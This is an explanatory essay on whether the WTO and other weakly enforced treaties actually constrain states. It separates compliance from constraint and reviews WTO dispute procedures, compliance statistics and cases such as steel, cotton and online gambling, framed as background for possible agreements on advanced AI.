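# Whether the WTO and other weakly enforced treaties constrain states, and what this means for agreements on advanced AI

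## What a binding treaty is and how to tell whether it constrains a state

A treaty is a written agreement between states that gives them duties under international law. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) cites a count of 10,189 treaties and other international agreements that the United States alone made between 1789 and 1979. Almost all such agreements are weakly enforced, meaning that no central body can compel states to obey them. An international court can usually hear a case only if the states involved have accepted its jurisdiction, and when a state breaks a rule, any consequences tend to come from other states.

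Supporters of a treaty on advanced AI often cite the World Trade Organization (WTO) when critics object that states ignore law nobody can enforce. The WTO administers the main rules of world trade, and its members mostly obey it even though it has no police. States have reasons to keep their word even without enforcement. They want other states to keep theirs, they will need partners again, and their officials follow established rules by routine. If those reasons hold for tariffs, where breaking the rules would please powerful industries at home, they might also hold for AI.

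A sceptic can accept that states comply with their treaties and still doubt that this shows the treaties constrain them. Governments write the treaties and choose which to join, so they could keep nearly all their promises while doing almost nothing they would not have done anyway. Compliance would be stronger evidence of constraint if a treaty required them to give up something they badly wanted.

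### The duty to keep a treaty, and the remedies for breach

The general rules on treaties are in the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969). Under Article 26, a treaty in force "is binding upon the parties to it", and they must perform it in good faith. Lawyers call this rule *pacta sunt servanda*, Latin for "agreements must be kept". The states that drafted the convention noted in its preamble that the rule was already universally recognised. "Binding" therefore means that a legal duty exists, whether or not anyone can enforce it. Under Article 27, a state cannot use its domestic law to justify failing to perform a treaty. A treaty creates no obligations for states that have not consented to it (Article 34).

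A state breaches a treaty when it violates a rule that still binds it. It withdraws when it leaves under the treaty's own terms, which is lawful. Many treaties have an exit clause. If a treaty has none, Article 56 allows withdrawal only if the parties meant to permit it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and then only with at least twelve months' notice. Chayes and Chayes point out that a lawful exit may weaken a treaty without violating it. This affects how to interpret compliance figures.

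Article 60 covers what the other parties may do after a "material" breach, meaning an unlawful repudiation of the treaty or the violation of a provision essential to its purpose. If there are only two parties, the injured one may end the treaty or suspend all or part of it. With many parties there are several routes:

- All the others, acting unanimously, may suspend or end the treaty, either towards the offender alone or altogether.
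- A party that the breach specially affects may suspend the treaty between itself and the offender.
- Any innocent party may suspend its own performance if the breach radically changes everyone's position. A disarmament treaty is the usual example, because one state's secret weapons alter the sums for all the rest.

These remedies release states from a duty. Article 60 imposes no fine and does not require anyone to repair the damage. Release hurts an offender only if it values what the other states stop doing. An exporting country that breaks a tariff agreement may lose access to foreign markets. But a government that tortures its own citizens loses nothing if a neighbour announces that it too may now torture people. In any case, the United Nations convention that contains Article 60 forbids suspending the provisions of humanitarian treaties that protect the human person.

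### Whether a rule without a policeman is law

One tradition holds that such rules are not really law. For the nineteenth-century English jurist John Austin, laws in the proper sense were commands that a political superior backs with the threat of a penalty. Because states have no superior, Austin's *The Province of Jurisprudence Determined* put much of international law in a class he called positive morality, along with the law of honour and the law of fashion, which are rules "set and enforced by mere opinion". More recently, Oxford Political Review's *How International Law is Law* (2024) describes a decade of growing scepticism along Austin's lines, on the grounds that states do not always comply and face too little threat of punishment when they don't.

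The standard answer comes from the Oxford legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, in *The Concept of Law* (1961). In the chapter *Laws, Commands, and Orders*, he described a gunman who orders a bank clerk to hand over the money. The gunman coerces the clerk but has no authority over him, and the clerk has no duty to obey. So a threat alone cannot make a rule binding. Hart also argued, in *Law as the Union of Primary and Secondary Rules*, that Austin's model of law as orders backed by threats does not fit ordinary domestic law. Even a criminal statute, the kind of law most like such an order, commonly applies to the people who enacted it, and rules on how to make a valid will or contract do not command anyone to do anything.

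Once the model fails for domestic law, the lack of a world police no longer settles whether international law is law. Hart acknowledged that states have no common legislature, courts with compulsory jurisdiction or central sanctions, and he compared this arrangement to a simple society that has rules of obligation and little else. *What Makes a Social Order Primitive?*, which defends his position, centres on this passage. Lesser (2014), in *H.L.A. Hart on International Law*, reads Hart as concluding that international law is law all the same.

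Some critics think even this conceded too much. *The concept of International Law in the Jurisprudence of H.L.A. Hart* criticizes Hart's habit of comparing international law to private and criminal law, when constitutional law would be the closer match. That seems right, because a government that defies its own supreme court has no police force above it, yet few people conclude that constitutions are not law.

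Hart's side has the better argument, but it establishes only that a state acts unlawfully when it breaks a treaty. Analysing the concept of law cannot show whether the legal duty to comply changed what the state did, because that is a question about behaviour.

### What high compliance shows

The American international lawyer Louis Henkin famously wrote in *How Nations Behave* that almost all nations observe almost all of their obligations "almost all of the time". Anthony D'Amato calls this the sentence about international law that has best stood the test of time, and asks why it would be true. Beth Simmons noted in a 1998 review of the research that even leading realists (scholars who explain world politics by power and interest), who are sceptical of international law, grant that compliance is fairly widespread.

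Still, nobody has measured whether Henkin's claim is true. Chayes and Chayes, who broadly agree with him, observe that people repeat it without evidence and that it is hard to see what the evidence would be. Their example is Iraq, which invaded Iran and Kuwait but respected its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia. Whether Iraq met three obligations out of five depends entirely on what one counts as an obligation and how one weights it, and a tally in which a border left alone offsets an invasion is not very useful. They are equally critical of the opposite maxim, that states keep treaties only when it suits them, because without an independent test of what suits a state, any act of compliance or breach is consistent with it.

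Even in a field with good records, compliance may be inferred rather than observed. In *The effectiveness of the WTO dispute settlement system*, Reich (2017) treats a losing state as having complied if the winner starts no follow-up proceedings, assuming that a dissatisfied winner would act.

Chayes and Chayes therefore adopt the working assumption that states generally tend to comply with treaties, and they give three reasons. Reassessing whether each rule is worth following takes a lot of work, so ministries follow the existing rule. An official who proposes an outright violation must make a strong case for it. States also negotiate treaties for years and involve many agencies, so the final text tends to suit the governments that sign it.

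The two authors think states seldom fall short of their treaty commitments out of deliberate defiance, and they stress three other reasons. The first is that treaty language is often unclear. World trade rules banned import quotas, so American lawyers arranged for Japanese steelmakers to limit their own sales "voluntarily", and whether that broke the rules was open to argument. The second is that many governments lack the capacity to do what they promised. To cut sulphur dioxide by 30 percent, for example, a government needs a working regulator that can change what power stations and drivers do. The third is that large social and economic changes take time after a treaty is signed. The remedies that follow are clearer rules, technical and financial help, openness about what each state is doing, and steady diplomatic pressure. The authors do not aim for perfect compliance, and they compare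 treaties to an American highway where traffic runs ten miles an hour over the limit and the police are content.

This became known as the managerial school. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, accepted its finding that compliance is generally good but rejected the lesson it drew. They imagine a school board member who wants to know whether cuts to music budgets do any harm. She attends concerts in her own district, where rehearsals are down by 75 percent, and in a district that made no cuts. The orchestras make equally few mistakes, so she concludes that rehearsals are useless, without noticing that her own district's orchestras have switched to easier pieces. States choose treaties in much the same way, and they seldom spend years negotiating one they expect to break.

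Compliance can be high because states join treaties they already meant to follow, which is called a selection effect. This can happen when unwilling states stay out, or when every state joins a treaty that requires little. To correct for this effect, Downs and his co-authors propose looking at a treaty's depth, which they define as how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it.

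They then argue that deeper treaties need stronger punishment, using a model of two countries that set tariffs against each other. Each does best in any single round by raising its own tariff, whatever the other does, though both gain if both hold back. Cheating pays once and brings a spell of high tariffs in return. If δ is the value today of a benefit one period away, a punishment lasting T periods deters cheating when

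gain from cheating once ≤ loss per period of punishment × (δ + δ² + … + δᵀ)

Downs and colleagues set the discount factor δ at 0.95 and start from tariffs of 100 percent. Two periods of punishment are enough to sustain a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 percent. As the cuts get deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty, so the punishment must last longer. Even if the victim never cooperates again, no cut deeper than 37.19 percent will hold. That figure depends on assumed payoffs and should not be taken as a fact about trade. The pattern is more general, but it holds only where each side is tempted to cheat. Downs and colleagues acknowledge that their argument fails if most treaties, like an agreement on which side of the road to drive, merely coordinate states that want the same thing.

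The reason states break rules therefore matters a great deal, and here the trade record favours Downs and his co-authors. European subsidies to oilseed processors, American limits on sugar imports and Japanese limits on beef and citrus all broke the world trade rules of the time, and Downs and his co-authors trace such breaches chiefly to the demands of domestic interest groups. Sattler, Spilker and Bernauer (2010), in *Dispute Settlement as Rule Clarification or Enforcement?*, tested the two schools directly on WTO disputes from 1995 to 2006. If unclear rules were the main cause, complicated disputes should drag on until a panel of experts rules and then end, because the ruling has clarified the law. If domestic interests were the main cause, disputes over politically powerful industries should be hard to settle at every stage. The second prediction held, but the first failed because complicated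 disputes also tended to continue past the ruling. Sattler, Spilker and Bernauer judge the managerial view "probably too optimistic", at least for trade.

Oil tankers are a harder case, which both schools cite as support. From 1954 a treaty limited how much oil a ship could discharge at sea, but for more than twenty years captains widely ignored the limits, which were nearly impossible to monitor. In 1978 governments switched to requiring separate ballast tanks, which kept oil and ballast water from mixing, and compliance rose to almost 100 percent. Chayes and Chayes argue that the new rule worked because a port official could check it easily. Downs and his co-authors reply that the same official could also detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost the owner some $20,000 a day. Easy checking and a stiff penalty arrived together, so the case can't show which of them raised compliance.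 But the tanks were expensive and took up cargo space, so owners had strong commercial reasons not to fit them. Near-perfect compliance here came with a large change in conduct, which shows that high compliance is not always a sign of an easy rule.

The schools are also closer than their slogans suggest. In *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, Downs describes the managerial position as holding that formal enforcement provisions are almost irrelevant. But Chayes and Chayes reserve coercion for egregious cases, and report that Japan joined a whaling moratorium only after the United States threatened trade sanctions.

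### Compliance and constraint

What the dispute needs is a measure other than compliance. Compliance is behaviour that matches the rule, for whatever reason. Constraint is the difference the treaty makes:

constraint = observed behaviour − behaviour without the treaty

Suppose that 95 of a treaty's 100 parties comply, that 90 of them would have done so without the treaty, and that the treaty caused no state to stop complying. Compliance is 95 percent, but the treaty raised it by only 5 percentage points. The treaty was still useful, because only ten states had to change their behaviour and five of them did so because of the treaty. The table shows this case between two others with the same compliance rate.

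| Would have complied anyway | Comply under the treaty | Effect of the treaty | States that had to change | Share of those that did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 95 | 0 points | 5 | none |
| 90 | 95 | 5 points | 10 | half |
| 20 | 95 | 75 points | 80 | about 94% |

An observer who knows only the second column cannot tell a dead letter from one of the most effective treaties ever written.

Withdrawal distorts the figures further. If the five states that break the rule in the middle case give notice and leave, compliance among the remaining parties rises to 100 percent, though no state has changed what it does. A treaty can also constrain a state that doesn't comply. If a state promises to cut its emissions by 30 percent and manages 20, when it would otherwise have cut nothing, it is in breach, but the treaty has constrained it a good deal. Neither compliance nor constraint shows whether the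 rule was any good. Chayes and Chayes recount that members of the whaling convention kept within their quotas while the whale population crashed, because the quotas were too high.

Nobody can observe what a state would have done without a treaty. Downs and colleagues suggest two stand-ins, the state of affairs when the treaty was signed or a projection of the trend before it, and admit that both are crude. An analyst using either one will credit the treaty with changes that had other causes. Downs and colleagues themselves say that shifts in technology, prices, domestic politics and ideas have done more for cooperation between states than all dispute settlement and enforcement. The stand-ins can also miss a treaty's real effects, because a government that starts to change course during the negotiations looks, by the time it signs, like one that would have changed anyway. Chayes and Chayes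 add that many treaties begin with almost no obligations and tighten by stages. Anyone judging the European agreement on air pollution by its first text, from 1979, would have found no constraint, because its members promised only to cooperate, but they accepted limits on sulphur dioxide in 1985 and on nitrogen oxides in 1988.

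## How WTO rulings are enforced and how often losing states obey

A government that loses a WTO case has already adopted the disputed policy and has usually defended it for years. If it then drops the policy, the ruling is a plausible cause, so these cases are better evidence of constraint than everyday observance of trade rules. Governments also cannot keep out of cases they expect to lose. Brewster and Chilton point out in *Supplying Compliance* that governments may send only easy disputes to a court that needs both sides' consent, whereas every WTO member accepts the jurisdiction of its tribunals in advance. The WTO also provides many cases to examine. *Informing WTO Reform* (Hoekman, Mavroidis and Saluste, 2020) counts 623 disputes between pairs of members from 1995 to July 2020, compared with 178 cases at the International Court of Justice since 1947.

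### From complaint to retaliation

The procedure comes from the Dispute Settlement Understanding, one of the agreements that set up the WTO. Members may not punish each other on their own judgement. They have to bring a case, and if neither side gives way it runs as follows:

1. The complaining government requests consultations, and the two sides have 60 days to settle. About a fifth of cases end in an agreement at this point.
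2. If the talks fail, the complainant can insist on a panel, normally three trade experts who serve for that case only. Most are former diplomats or academics from countries outside the dispute. If the two sides cannot agree on names within 20 days, either can ask the WTO's Director-General to choose. The panel establishes the facts and applies the law, and it has six months to do so, or nine at most.
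3. Either side can appeal on points of law to the Appellate Body, a standing court of seven members, three of whom hear each case. It has up to 90 days. (It stopped working in December 2019, and these steps describe the original design.)
4. The Dispute Settlement Body, on which every member sits, adopts the report unless all members object. Since "all members" includes the winner, adoption is close to automatic.
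5. A loser that cannot comply at once gets a "reasonable period of time", typically twelve to fifteen months. The two sides agree on its length or an arbitrator decides.
6. If they disagree about whether the loser has done enough, a compliance panel rules on that, with the original panellists where possible. Either side can appeal again.
7. If the breach continues, the winner can ask for permission to retaliate. When the loser objects to the amount, arbitrators set a ceiling equal to the harm the breach is doing to the winner's trade. Neither side can appeal against that figure.
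8. The Dispute Settlement Body then authorises retaliation, and the winner may raise tariffs on the loser's goods up to the ceiling until the loser complies. Other members that the breach has hurt may not join in.

Retaliation costs the winner something too, because a tariff on the loser's goods raises prices for the winner's own consumers.

Under WTO rules, a case with an appeal should take no more than 18 or 19 months from the request for consultations to the adoption of the report. Reich found that complaints from 1995 to 1999 that went to a ruling took 23 months on average, including those without an appeal, and that complaints from 2007 to 2011 took 28. Eight of the complaints filed in 2013 had produced adopted reports by May 2017, after an average of 34 months. The number of new disputes had fallen by about half in the meantime, so a growing caseload cannot explain the longer delays.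 Panels blamed a shortage of experienced lawyers in the WTO's secretariat and of available panellists, as well as the time that translation takes.

The Appellate Body could overturn a panel's reading of the law, but it could not send the case back to the panel to find the facts that the new reading required. For this reason, it had to leave at least one issue unresolved in 27 of its 122 decisions from 1995 to 2015.

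### Why delay pays

WTO remedies do not cover past losses. Nobody can force the losing state to compensate exporters for trade they lost before the ruling or while the state was deciding how to comply. The rules do mention compensation, but it is voluntary and usually takes the form of lower tariffs on other goods. Arbitrators base retaliation on the current level of harm, so, as Brewster and Chilton note, the winner cannot recover even the losses it suffered after the reasonable period for compliance ran out.

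Suppose an illegal import barrier is worth $10 million a month to a government, in political support or in profits for a favoured industry. If the case takes 28 months and the government then gets 12 months to comply, it can keep the barrier for 40 months, collect benefits worth $400 million, withdraw the barrier on the last day and owe nothing. The case would appear in the statistics as successful compliance. A compliance panel and arbitration over the amount of retaliation would give the government even more time.

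Reich adds that a government with a reputation for stalling keeps the benefits of its trade barrier during the case and also makes every future case against it look more expensive, so some injured states will accept a poor compromise or not complain at all.

A government that cares enough about a policy may never comply. Hoekman and colleagues describe this using a distinction from contract law. Under a "property rule", a party must do what it promised unless the other side releases it. Under a "liability rule", it may break the promise and pay set damages. The text of the Dispute Settlement Understanding follows the property rule, since it treats retaliation as temporary and obliges the loser to keep reporting its progress towards compliance. In practice, Hoekman and colleagues say, citing earlier work by Schwartz and Sykes, members can "buy their way out of the contract".

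Brewster and Chilton go further and read the rules as making compliance only the preferred option. The text suggests otherwise, because the duty to comply continues during retaliation. But a state that refuses to comply faces nothing worse than retaliation, so on either reading a government willing to accept it can keep breaking the rules.

There is an economic case for letting governments keep an illegal policy and accept retaliation. If retaliation equals the harm done abroad, a government will keep the policy only when it values it more than that harm, and in those cases forcing compliance may do more damage than good. But retaliation doesn't compensate the injured exporters, and it begins years after the injury. If the winning country is small, its retaliation may also be too small to notice. In the model of Downs and colleagues, deeper tariff cuts took more punishment to sustain. WTO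 retaliation can last as long as the breach, but its limit depends on the harm to exporters and doesn't rise with a government's temptation to break the rules. It is therefore weakest against the policies that governments most want to keep.

### What happened when losers could block a ruling

The procedure was weaker before 1995, when the losing state could block a ruling. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the 1947 treaty that the WTO took over and extended, a panel's report took effect only by consensus. For four years, the United States blocked a ruling against its tax breaks for exporters.

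Other countries also blocked rulings in favour of the United States, which responded by imposing unilateral sanctions under Section 301 of its Trade Act of 1974. These sanctions angered Europe and Japan. The WTO procedure was a bargain in which the United States got rulings that the loser could not block, with deadlines modelled on those in Section 301, and the other countries got a ban on unilateral sanctions.

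Governments complied with most rulings under the GATT despite its weak penalties, which suggests that penalties are not the only reason they obey trade rulings. *A Statistical Profile of GATT Dispute Settlement Cases* (Hudec, Kennedy and Sgarbossa, 1993) covers all 207 complaints from 1948 to 1989. These led to 68 rulings of violation, and the study established the outcome of 67. In 60 of those cases (90 percent), the losing government removed at least a significant part of the offending measure, and in 45 it removed all or nearly all of it.

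Hudec and colleagues also asked why the measures ended, which compliance figures usually leave out. In eight of the 45 cases of full compliance, the government had acted for domestic reasons or had let the measure expire on schedule. In the other 37, or 55 percent of the 67 rulings, the loser complied in response to the GATT case. This is a much better guide to constraint than the 90 percent figure, although it excludes partial corrections, some of which the rulings must have caused.

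Compliance also got worse as governments asked more of the system. Every ruling of violation before 1980 led to at least partial correction, but in the 1980s only 33 of 40 did. Hudec and colleagues think the early success was somewhat artificial, because the officials who ran the GATT avoided battles they could not win. This is a selection effect like the one among treaties. More than half of all complaints came in the 1980s, and some challenged measures with powerful domestic supporters. The failures were concentrated in cases against the United States, the European Community and Canada.

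Hudec and colleagues identified nine complaints that were probably valid but that the complainant dropped before a ruling because it saw no prospect of success. In six of these, the complainant had given in to an illegal trade barrier meant to force some other concession from it. Including the nine lowers the share of valid complaints with a positive result, counting settlements, from 95 to 88 percent. Weaker countries were more likely to withdraw before a ruling.

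Scholars disagree about whether the WTO's stronger procedure made governments more likely to comply. In the research Brewster and Chilton review, Busch and Reinhardt found no improvement on subjects the GATT already covered. Zangl found better compliance in disputes between the United States and the European Union and among rich countries generally. Posner and Yoo argued that compliance had fallen because independent judges issue rulings that governments find harder to accept. The mix of cases also changed, so simply comparing compliance rates before and after 1995 would not settle the question.

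### Counting obedience under the WTO

The most quoted figure for WTO compliance, about 80 percent, comes from Reich's proxy, which counts a loser as having complied unless the winner asks to retaliate. From 1995 to 2015, panels or the Appellate Body found at least one violation in 141 disputes. Winners asked to retaliate in 27 of them, or 19 percent. Several disputes had more than one complainant, and counting each winning complainant separately gives 38 requests out of 192, or 20 percent.

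The record looks much worse in the reports of compliance panels, where only three of the 36 issued between 1995 and 2016 found that the losing state had complied in full. This isn't a compliance rate, because a satisfied winner has no reason to ask for a compliance panel. Reich argues that the figure is evidence of stalling, since losing states that were honestly unsure what the rulings required should have won more often. Of the 33 cases that went against them, 21 also led to a request to retaliate.

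His inference is reasonable but probably too strong, because governments tend to press strong complaints. Complainants won 92 percent of the time before compliance panels, which is not far above the 85 percent of GATT rulings they won in the 1980s, when the question was whether the measure was legal in the first place.

The average of 80 percent also hides a very uneven record. The United States was the target of 26 of the 38 requests to retaliate, the European Union of six and Canada of three, while Japan, Brazil and Australia each faced one. Reich reports 75 winning complainants against the United States and 52 against developing countries. If these come from the same 192, the requests divide like this:

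| Losing member | Winning complainants | Requests to retaliate | Share that asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 75 | 26 | 35% |
| Developing countries | 52 | 1 | 2% |
| All other members | 65 | 11 | 17% |
| Total | 192 | 38 | 20% |

In cases lost by countries other than the United States, 12 of 117 winners, or about 10 percent, asked to retaliate. If each request counts as a failure to comply, the United States complied about 65 percent of the time and other countries about 90 percent. Eight of the requests against the United States concern one law, the Byrd Amendment of 2000, which gave anti-dumping duties (extra tariffs on goods that foreign firms sell too cheaply) to the American companies competing with those goods. Without those eight complainants, 18 of 67 winners against the United States asked to retaliate, or 27 percent, still well above the rate for other countries. China,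 which some scholars had expected to flood the system with disputes when it joined in 2001, had faced no requests.

The proxy can overstate compliance, because a weak country that wins may see no point in asking to retaliate, or may be afraid to. Reich cites Zejan and Bartels, who found that donors tend to cut aid to developing countries that bring trade cases against them. Many poor countries never get as far as a ruling, and by May 2017 none of those that Reich classes as low-income had brought a complaint. The proxy can also understate compliance, because a loser that complies only after the winner has asked to retaliate counts as a failure, even if it complies fully. Reich suggests that the two errors may offset each other.

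Brewster and Chilton examined 37 disputes that the United States had lost on the main issue, using a Congressional Research Service report to see which ones it had resolved by early 2012. It had complied in 24 and not in 13. That failure rate of 35 percent matches the figure from Reich's proxy.

The two lists agree much less about which cases failed. Seven of the disputes that Brewster and Chilton name as unresolved are missing from Reich's list of requests to retaliate, though some of those rulings were recent and the United States soon acted on them. Conversely, Reich's list includes the European Union's request to retaliate over American tax breaks for exporters, which Congress repealed in 2004, four years after the ruling. The offsetting errors that Reich supposed do seem to exist, at least for the United States, so his proxy gives a fair total but doesn't reliably show whether the losing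 state complied in any one dispute.

Neither method separates compliance from constraint, which Hudec and colleagues tried to do. *Dispute Settlement Compliance Dataset (DISCOD)* (Yildirim 2019) lists the law, regulation or other event that ended each breach. In several cases the measure expired, including US limits on underwear from Costa Rica, US restrictions on European wheat gluten, and Korea's aid to its shipbuilders. A government that let a measure lapse might have renewed it if it had not lost the case, or it may never have intended to. The 80 percent may therefore include some rulings that changed nothing.

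### Which rulings governments resist

Losing governments often obey one ruling promptly and put off another for years. Spilker (2012), in *Compliance with WTO Dispute Rulings*, studied 96 rulings on complaints filed by 2006 and measured the time until the winner officially accepted that the loser had complied. Compared with disputes over tariffs or quotas on manufactured goods, the chance of compliance at any given moment was 86 percent lower when the tariff or quota protected farm goods. It was 90 percent lower when manufactured goods were protected by a more complicated barrier, such as a subsidy, a safety rule or an anti-dumping duty.

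Spilker attributes the delays to well-organised farmers and to governments using complicated barriers to buy time for industries they want to protect. If these two factors fully explained the delays, farm goods behind complicated barriers should have been the slowest, but all the groups outside the baseline took about equally long. Complicated laws may also take longer to rewrite, as Chayes and Chayes would expect, and the length of a delay doesn't show whether a government was stalling or struggling to comply.

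Brewster and Chilton found a stronger pattern in the American cases. When Congress had to change a law, the United States was between 42 and 63 percentage points more likely to be in breach than when the president or an agency could act alone. One reason is that a bill has to pass both houses, often with more than a simple majority in the Senate. The president also has to deal with the governments that a breach angers, while a member of Congress may win votes by defying an international court. Even when the United States complied in full, it took an average of 1,022 days from the first complaint.

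The evidence that retaliation drives compliance is weak. If it did, the United States should have complied most readily when the winner was a large buyer of American goods, which could do the most damage by retaliating. Brewster and Chilton found no significant effect of this kind, although with only 37 cases they could easily have missed one. Spilker did find that losers took longer to comply when the winner depended more on the loser's market than the loser did on the winner's, but this result was no longer statistically significant when she added measures of how well each government could handle trade law. The threat of retaliation may well matter in particular disputes, but these studies do not show that it explains compliance in general.

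Domestic politics explains more of the variation in compliance. Peritz studied the WTO and the European Union's Court of Justice. In her summary, *Book and WTO Dispute Data*, she concludes that both promote cooperation, but that states are less likely to comply when a domestic industry has the political power to obstruct compliance. This fits what Sattler and colleagues found about disputes over powerful industries.

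The wording of a ruling can also affect compliance. Some scholars think governments welcome losing at the WTO because they can blame the ruling for a reform they wanted anyway. Creamer's *Dilemmas of Delegation* (2016) tested a version of this idea by measuring how far each ruling endorsed parts of the loser's policy while condemning the rest. Governments that needed new legislation to comply did so more often and sooner after a partly favourable ruling, presumably because such a ruling was easier to defend to lawmakers. The wording had no visible effect where the executive could act alone.

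### Steel, cotton and online gambling

The same procedure ended very differently in three cases that the United States lost. In March 2002 President George W. Bush imposed tariffs of up to 30 percent on many steel imports. He planned to keep them for three years as "safeguards", temporary barriers that WTO rules permit when a surge of imports injures an industry. Eight members brought cases, including the European Union, Japan, China and Brazil, and in November 2003 the Appellate Body confirmed that the tariffs were illegal. By then the European Union had planned to retaliate against about $2.2 billion of American goods. Bush withdrew the tariffs by proclamation in December, before any retaliation took effect, so the WTO never had to authorise an amount.

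The steel case was largely a success for the WTO, but American producers had already enjoyed 21 months of illegal protection, for which the United States faced no penalty. At most, the ruling ended the tariffs about 15 months early. American manufacturers that bought steel had also been complaining about its price, so the president had other reasons to lift the tariffs.

Brazil's case against American cotton subsidies began in September 2002 and lasted twelve years. The United States lost, made some changes, and lost again before a compliance panel. In 2009 arbitrators allowed Brazil to impose about $147 million a year in retaliation for one group of subsidies, plus an amount for export credit guarantees that would vary with their use. For retaliation above a certain threshold, Brazil could also suspend its protection of American patents and copyrights, and it prepared to do so.

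In April 2010 the United States agreed to pay $147.3 million a year into a fund for Brazilian cotton growers, and Brazil agreed to hold off on retaliating. This allowed the United States to keep its main subsidies in place until Congress passed a new farm law in 2014. A final payment of $300 million closed the case that year.

The cotton dispute also shows how much compliance figures depend on who codes the cases. Brewster and Chilton count it among their 13 failures, but Yildirim lists an act of Congress and an April 2010 press release from the Office of the US Trade Representative as the measures that brought compliance.

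In March 2003 Antigua and Barbuda, a Caribbean state with an online betting industry, complained about American laws that kept its firms from serving customers in the United States. Antigua won, but the two sides then disagreed over the value of the lost trade, which Antigua put at $3.443 billion a year and the United States at $3.3 million. In December 2007 the arbitrators settled on $21 million, less than 1 percent of Antigua's claim. They allowed Antigua to retaliate by suspending American intellectual property rights, since tariffs on American goods would mostly have hurt its own consumers. Brewster and Chilton list gambling as one of three disputes in which the United States had taken no steps towards compliance by 2012, and Yildirim still recorded non-compliance in 2019.

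The steel and gambling cases differ in two ways, either of which could explain the different outcomes. The president could end the steel tariffs alone, while only Congress could change the gambling laws, and the winners in the steel case included America's largest trading partners. The cotton case falls between them, because ending the subsidies also required Congress, but Brazil was large enough to threaten American patent holders. That threat got Brazil money from the United States, but for several years it did not end the subsidies.

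## Whether trade rules change trade policy

A government can comply with a WTO ruling and still import no more than before, or it may never lose a case because its commitments let it charge almost any tariff it wants. Judging whether trade rules constrain governments therefore requires some idea of the tariffs they would choose without the rules. Economists have a theory of how governments would set those tariffs.

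### Why large countries promise each other low tariffs

The standard account comes from the economists Kyle Bagwell and Robert Staiger. It starts with a country that buys enough of a product to affect its world price. Suppose the country puts a $10 tariff on a machine that foreign firms sell for $100. To avoid losing sales in such a large market, the firms cut their price to $94. Buyers now pay $104 and the treasury collects $10, of which foreigners have in effect paid $6. The country also loses when some buyers give up on the machine or pay more for a worse one made at home. But if the tariff is moderate, the gain at foreigners' expense can exceed that loss.

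Its trading partners can do the same. Once they all have, the gains largely cancel out and they all trade less. Bown and Reynolds (2017) summarise Bagwell and Staiger's 1999 argument that reciprocal tariff cuts get large countries out of this prisoner's dilemma. A country that cuts its tariff alone pays more for its imports, but if two countries cut together, each also gets a better price for its exports, and both gain from the extra trade.

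This explains why states are tempted to cheat in the model of Downs and colleagues, and it implies that a large country's tariff can be low because trade rules constrain it. If the theory is right, countries joining the WTO should have to cut tariffs most where those tariffs push the most cost onto foreigners. Bagwell and Staiger later tested the theory on product-level tariffs from 16 countries and found results consistent with it.

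Under the theory, a small country has no such reason to want high tariffs, because it cannot move world prices. But it may have another reason to sign. Goldstein, Rivers and Tomz (2007), in *Institutions in International Relations*, describe a second argument, in which leaders use trade agreements to protect themselves from later pressure by domestic industries. Such a government joins because it wants low tariffs, which looks like a selection effect, but the treaty may still constrain its successors.

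### What happens to trade after a ruling

If rulings remove trade barriers, imports of the disputed goods should rise afterwards. Chaudoin, Kucik and Pelc (2016), in *Do WTO disputes actually increase trade?*, found that on average they do not. A blog post with almost the same title, *Do WTO Disputes Increase Trade?*, quotes an earlier draft that explains the method. The three political scientists took the value of each country's imports of each product from 1995 to 2010, using six-digit customs codes, which separate goods much more finely than whole industries. They then estimated an equation of roughly this form:

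log(imports) = effect of a dispute + country-and-year term + country-and-product term + error

The country-and-year term removes anything that moves all of a country's imports at once, such as a recession. The country-and-product term accounts for some countries always buying a lot of a particular product, such as steel. The remaining comparison is between growth in imports of the disputed product and growth in the same country's other imports. Imports of the disputed product grew by less than 10 percent more, a difference that was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Trade did seem to rise after disputes over safeguards, the kind of barrier in the American steel case, but not after disputes over anti-dumping duties, food safety or agriculture.

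The blogger found this hard to believe, because a country that completely removes an anti-dumping duty should import more. He wondered whether the estimate covered all disputes or only those where the loser had carried out a ruling. The headline figure covers all disputes, which matters because complainants won only 116 of the 316 filed between 1995 and 2010 over imports of identifiable products, and dropped 106.

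Rulings look more effective when disputes are separated by outcome. In the same 316 disputes, imports of the product rose 8 to 19 percent more after the complainant won than after it dropped the case. Officially announced settlements were associated with lower imports, perhaps because some are deals to manage trade.

Part of the disagreement comes from how each comparison counts exporters. Chaudoin and his co-authors add up a country's imports from everywhere, while the more favourable comparison treats each exporting country as a separate observation. Suppose one exporter sells $100 million of a product to the losing country and nine others sell $1 million each. If the nine small exporters double their sales after the ruling and the large one's sales don't change, exporters' sales grow by 90 percent on average, but total imports rise by only 8 percent. This difference in counting can't be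 the whole explanation, because the favourable result also held among the largest exporters.

Bechtel and Sattler, in *What is litigation in the world trade organization worth?*, also found gains. They matched pairs of countries that had been through a panel ruling with similar pairs that had not. They estimated that complainants' exports to the losing country in the sector concerned rose by about $7.7 billion in the three years after a ruling. Their sectors are much broader than six-digit products, and exports in a sector can grow for reasons unrelated to the disputed barrier.

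Complainants did not consistently gain more than countries that had joined the case only as third parties. The most-favoured-nation (MFN) rule should produce this result, because it requires a WTO member to give all other members the same tariff treatment, apart from listed exceptions such as free trade areas. *Trade policy under the GATT/WTO* (Bown 2004) examined exporters from countries outside the dispute and found signs that the losing government had opened its market to them too. A government that cared only about avoiding retaliation would have had little reason to do this, because only the winner of a case may retaliate.

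Trade flows are an imperfect test of whether a government changed its policy, because a government can remove an illegal barrier as the rules require and foreign firms may still sell nothing if buyers prefer local goods. Davis (2016), in *Deterring Disputes*, therefore looked for changes in the barriers themselves. She used the US Trade Representative's annual reports to Congress from 1995 to 2004, which list foreign trade barriers that American exporters complain about. The United States took some of these to the WTO and negotiated over others, which gave her the comparison group that studies of WTO cases usually lack. Filing a case was more likely than negotiation to bring progress on a barrier.

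This is some of the better evidence that the WTO procedure changes policy, but it has two weaknesses. The United States chose which barriers to litigate and may have chosen those it expected to remove. The reports also come from the office that brought the cases, which could exaggerate its success, though Davis thinks this is unlikely because the affected industries would tell Congress if their problem remained.

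She also argues that rulings deter later violations. Under the WTO, past disputes made new ones less likely as they accumulated, which had not been true under the GATT, and the number of complaints fell between 1995 and 2015. But governments would also file fewer cases if they had grown tired of the delays that Reich describes.

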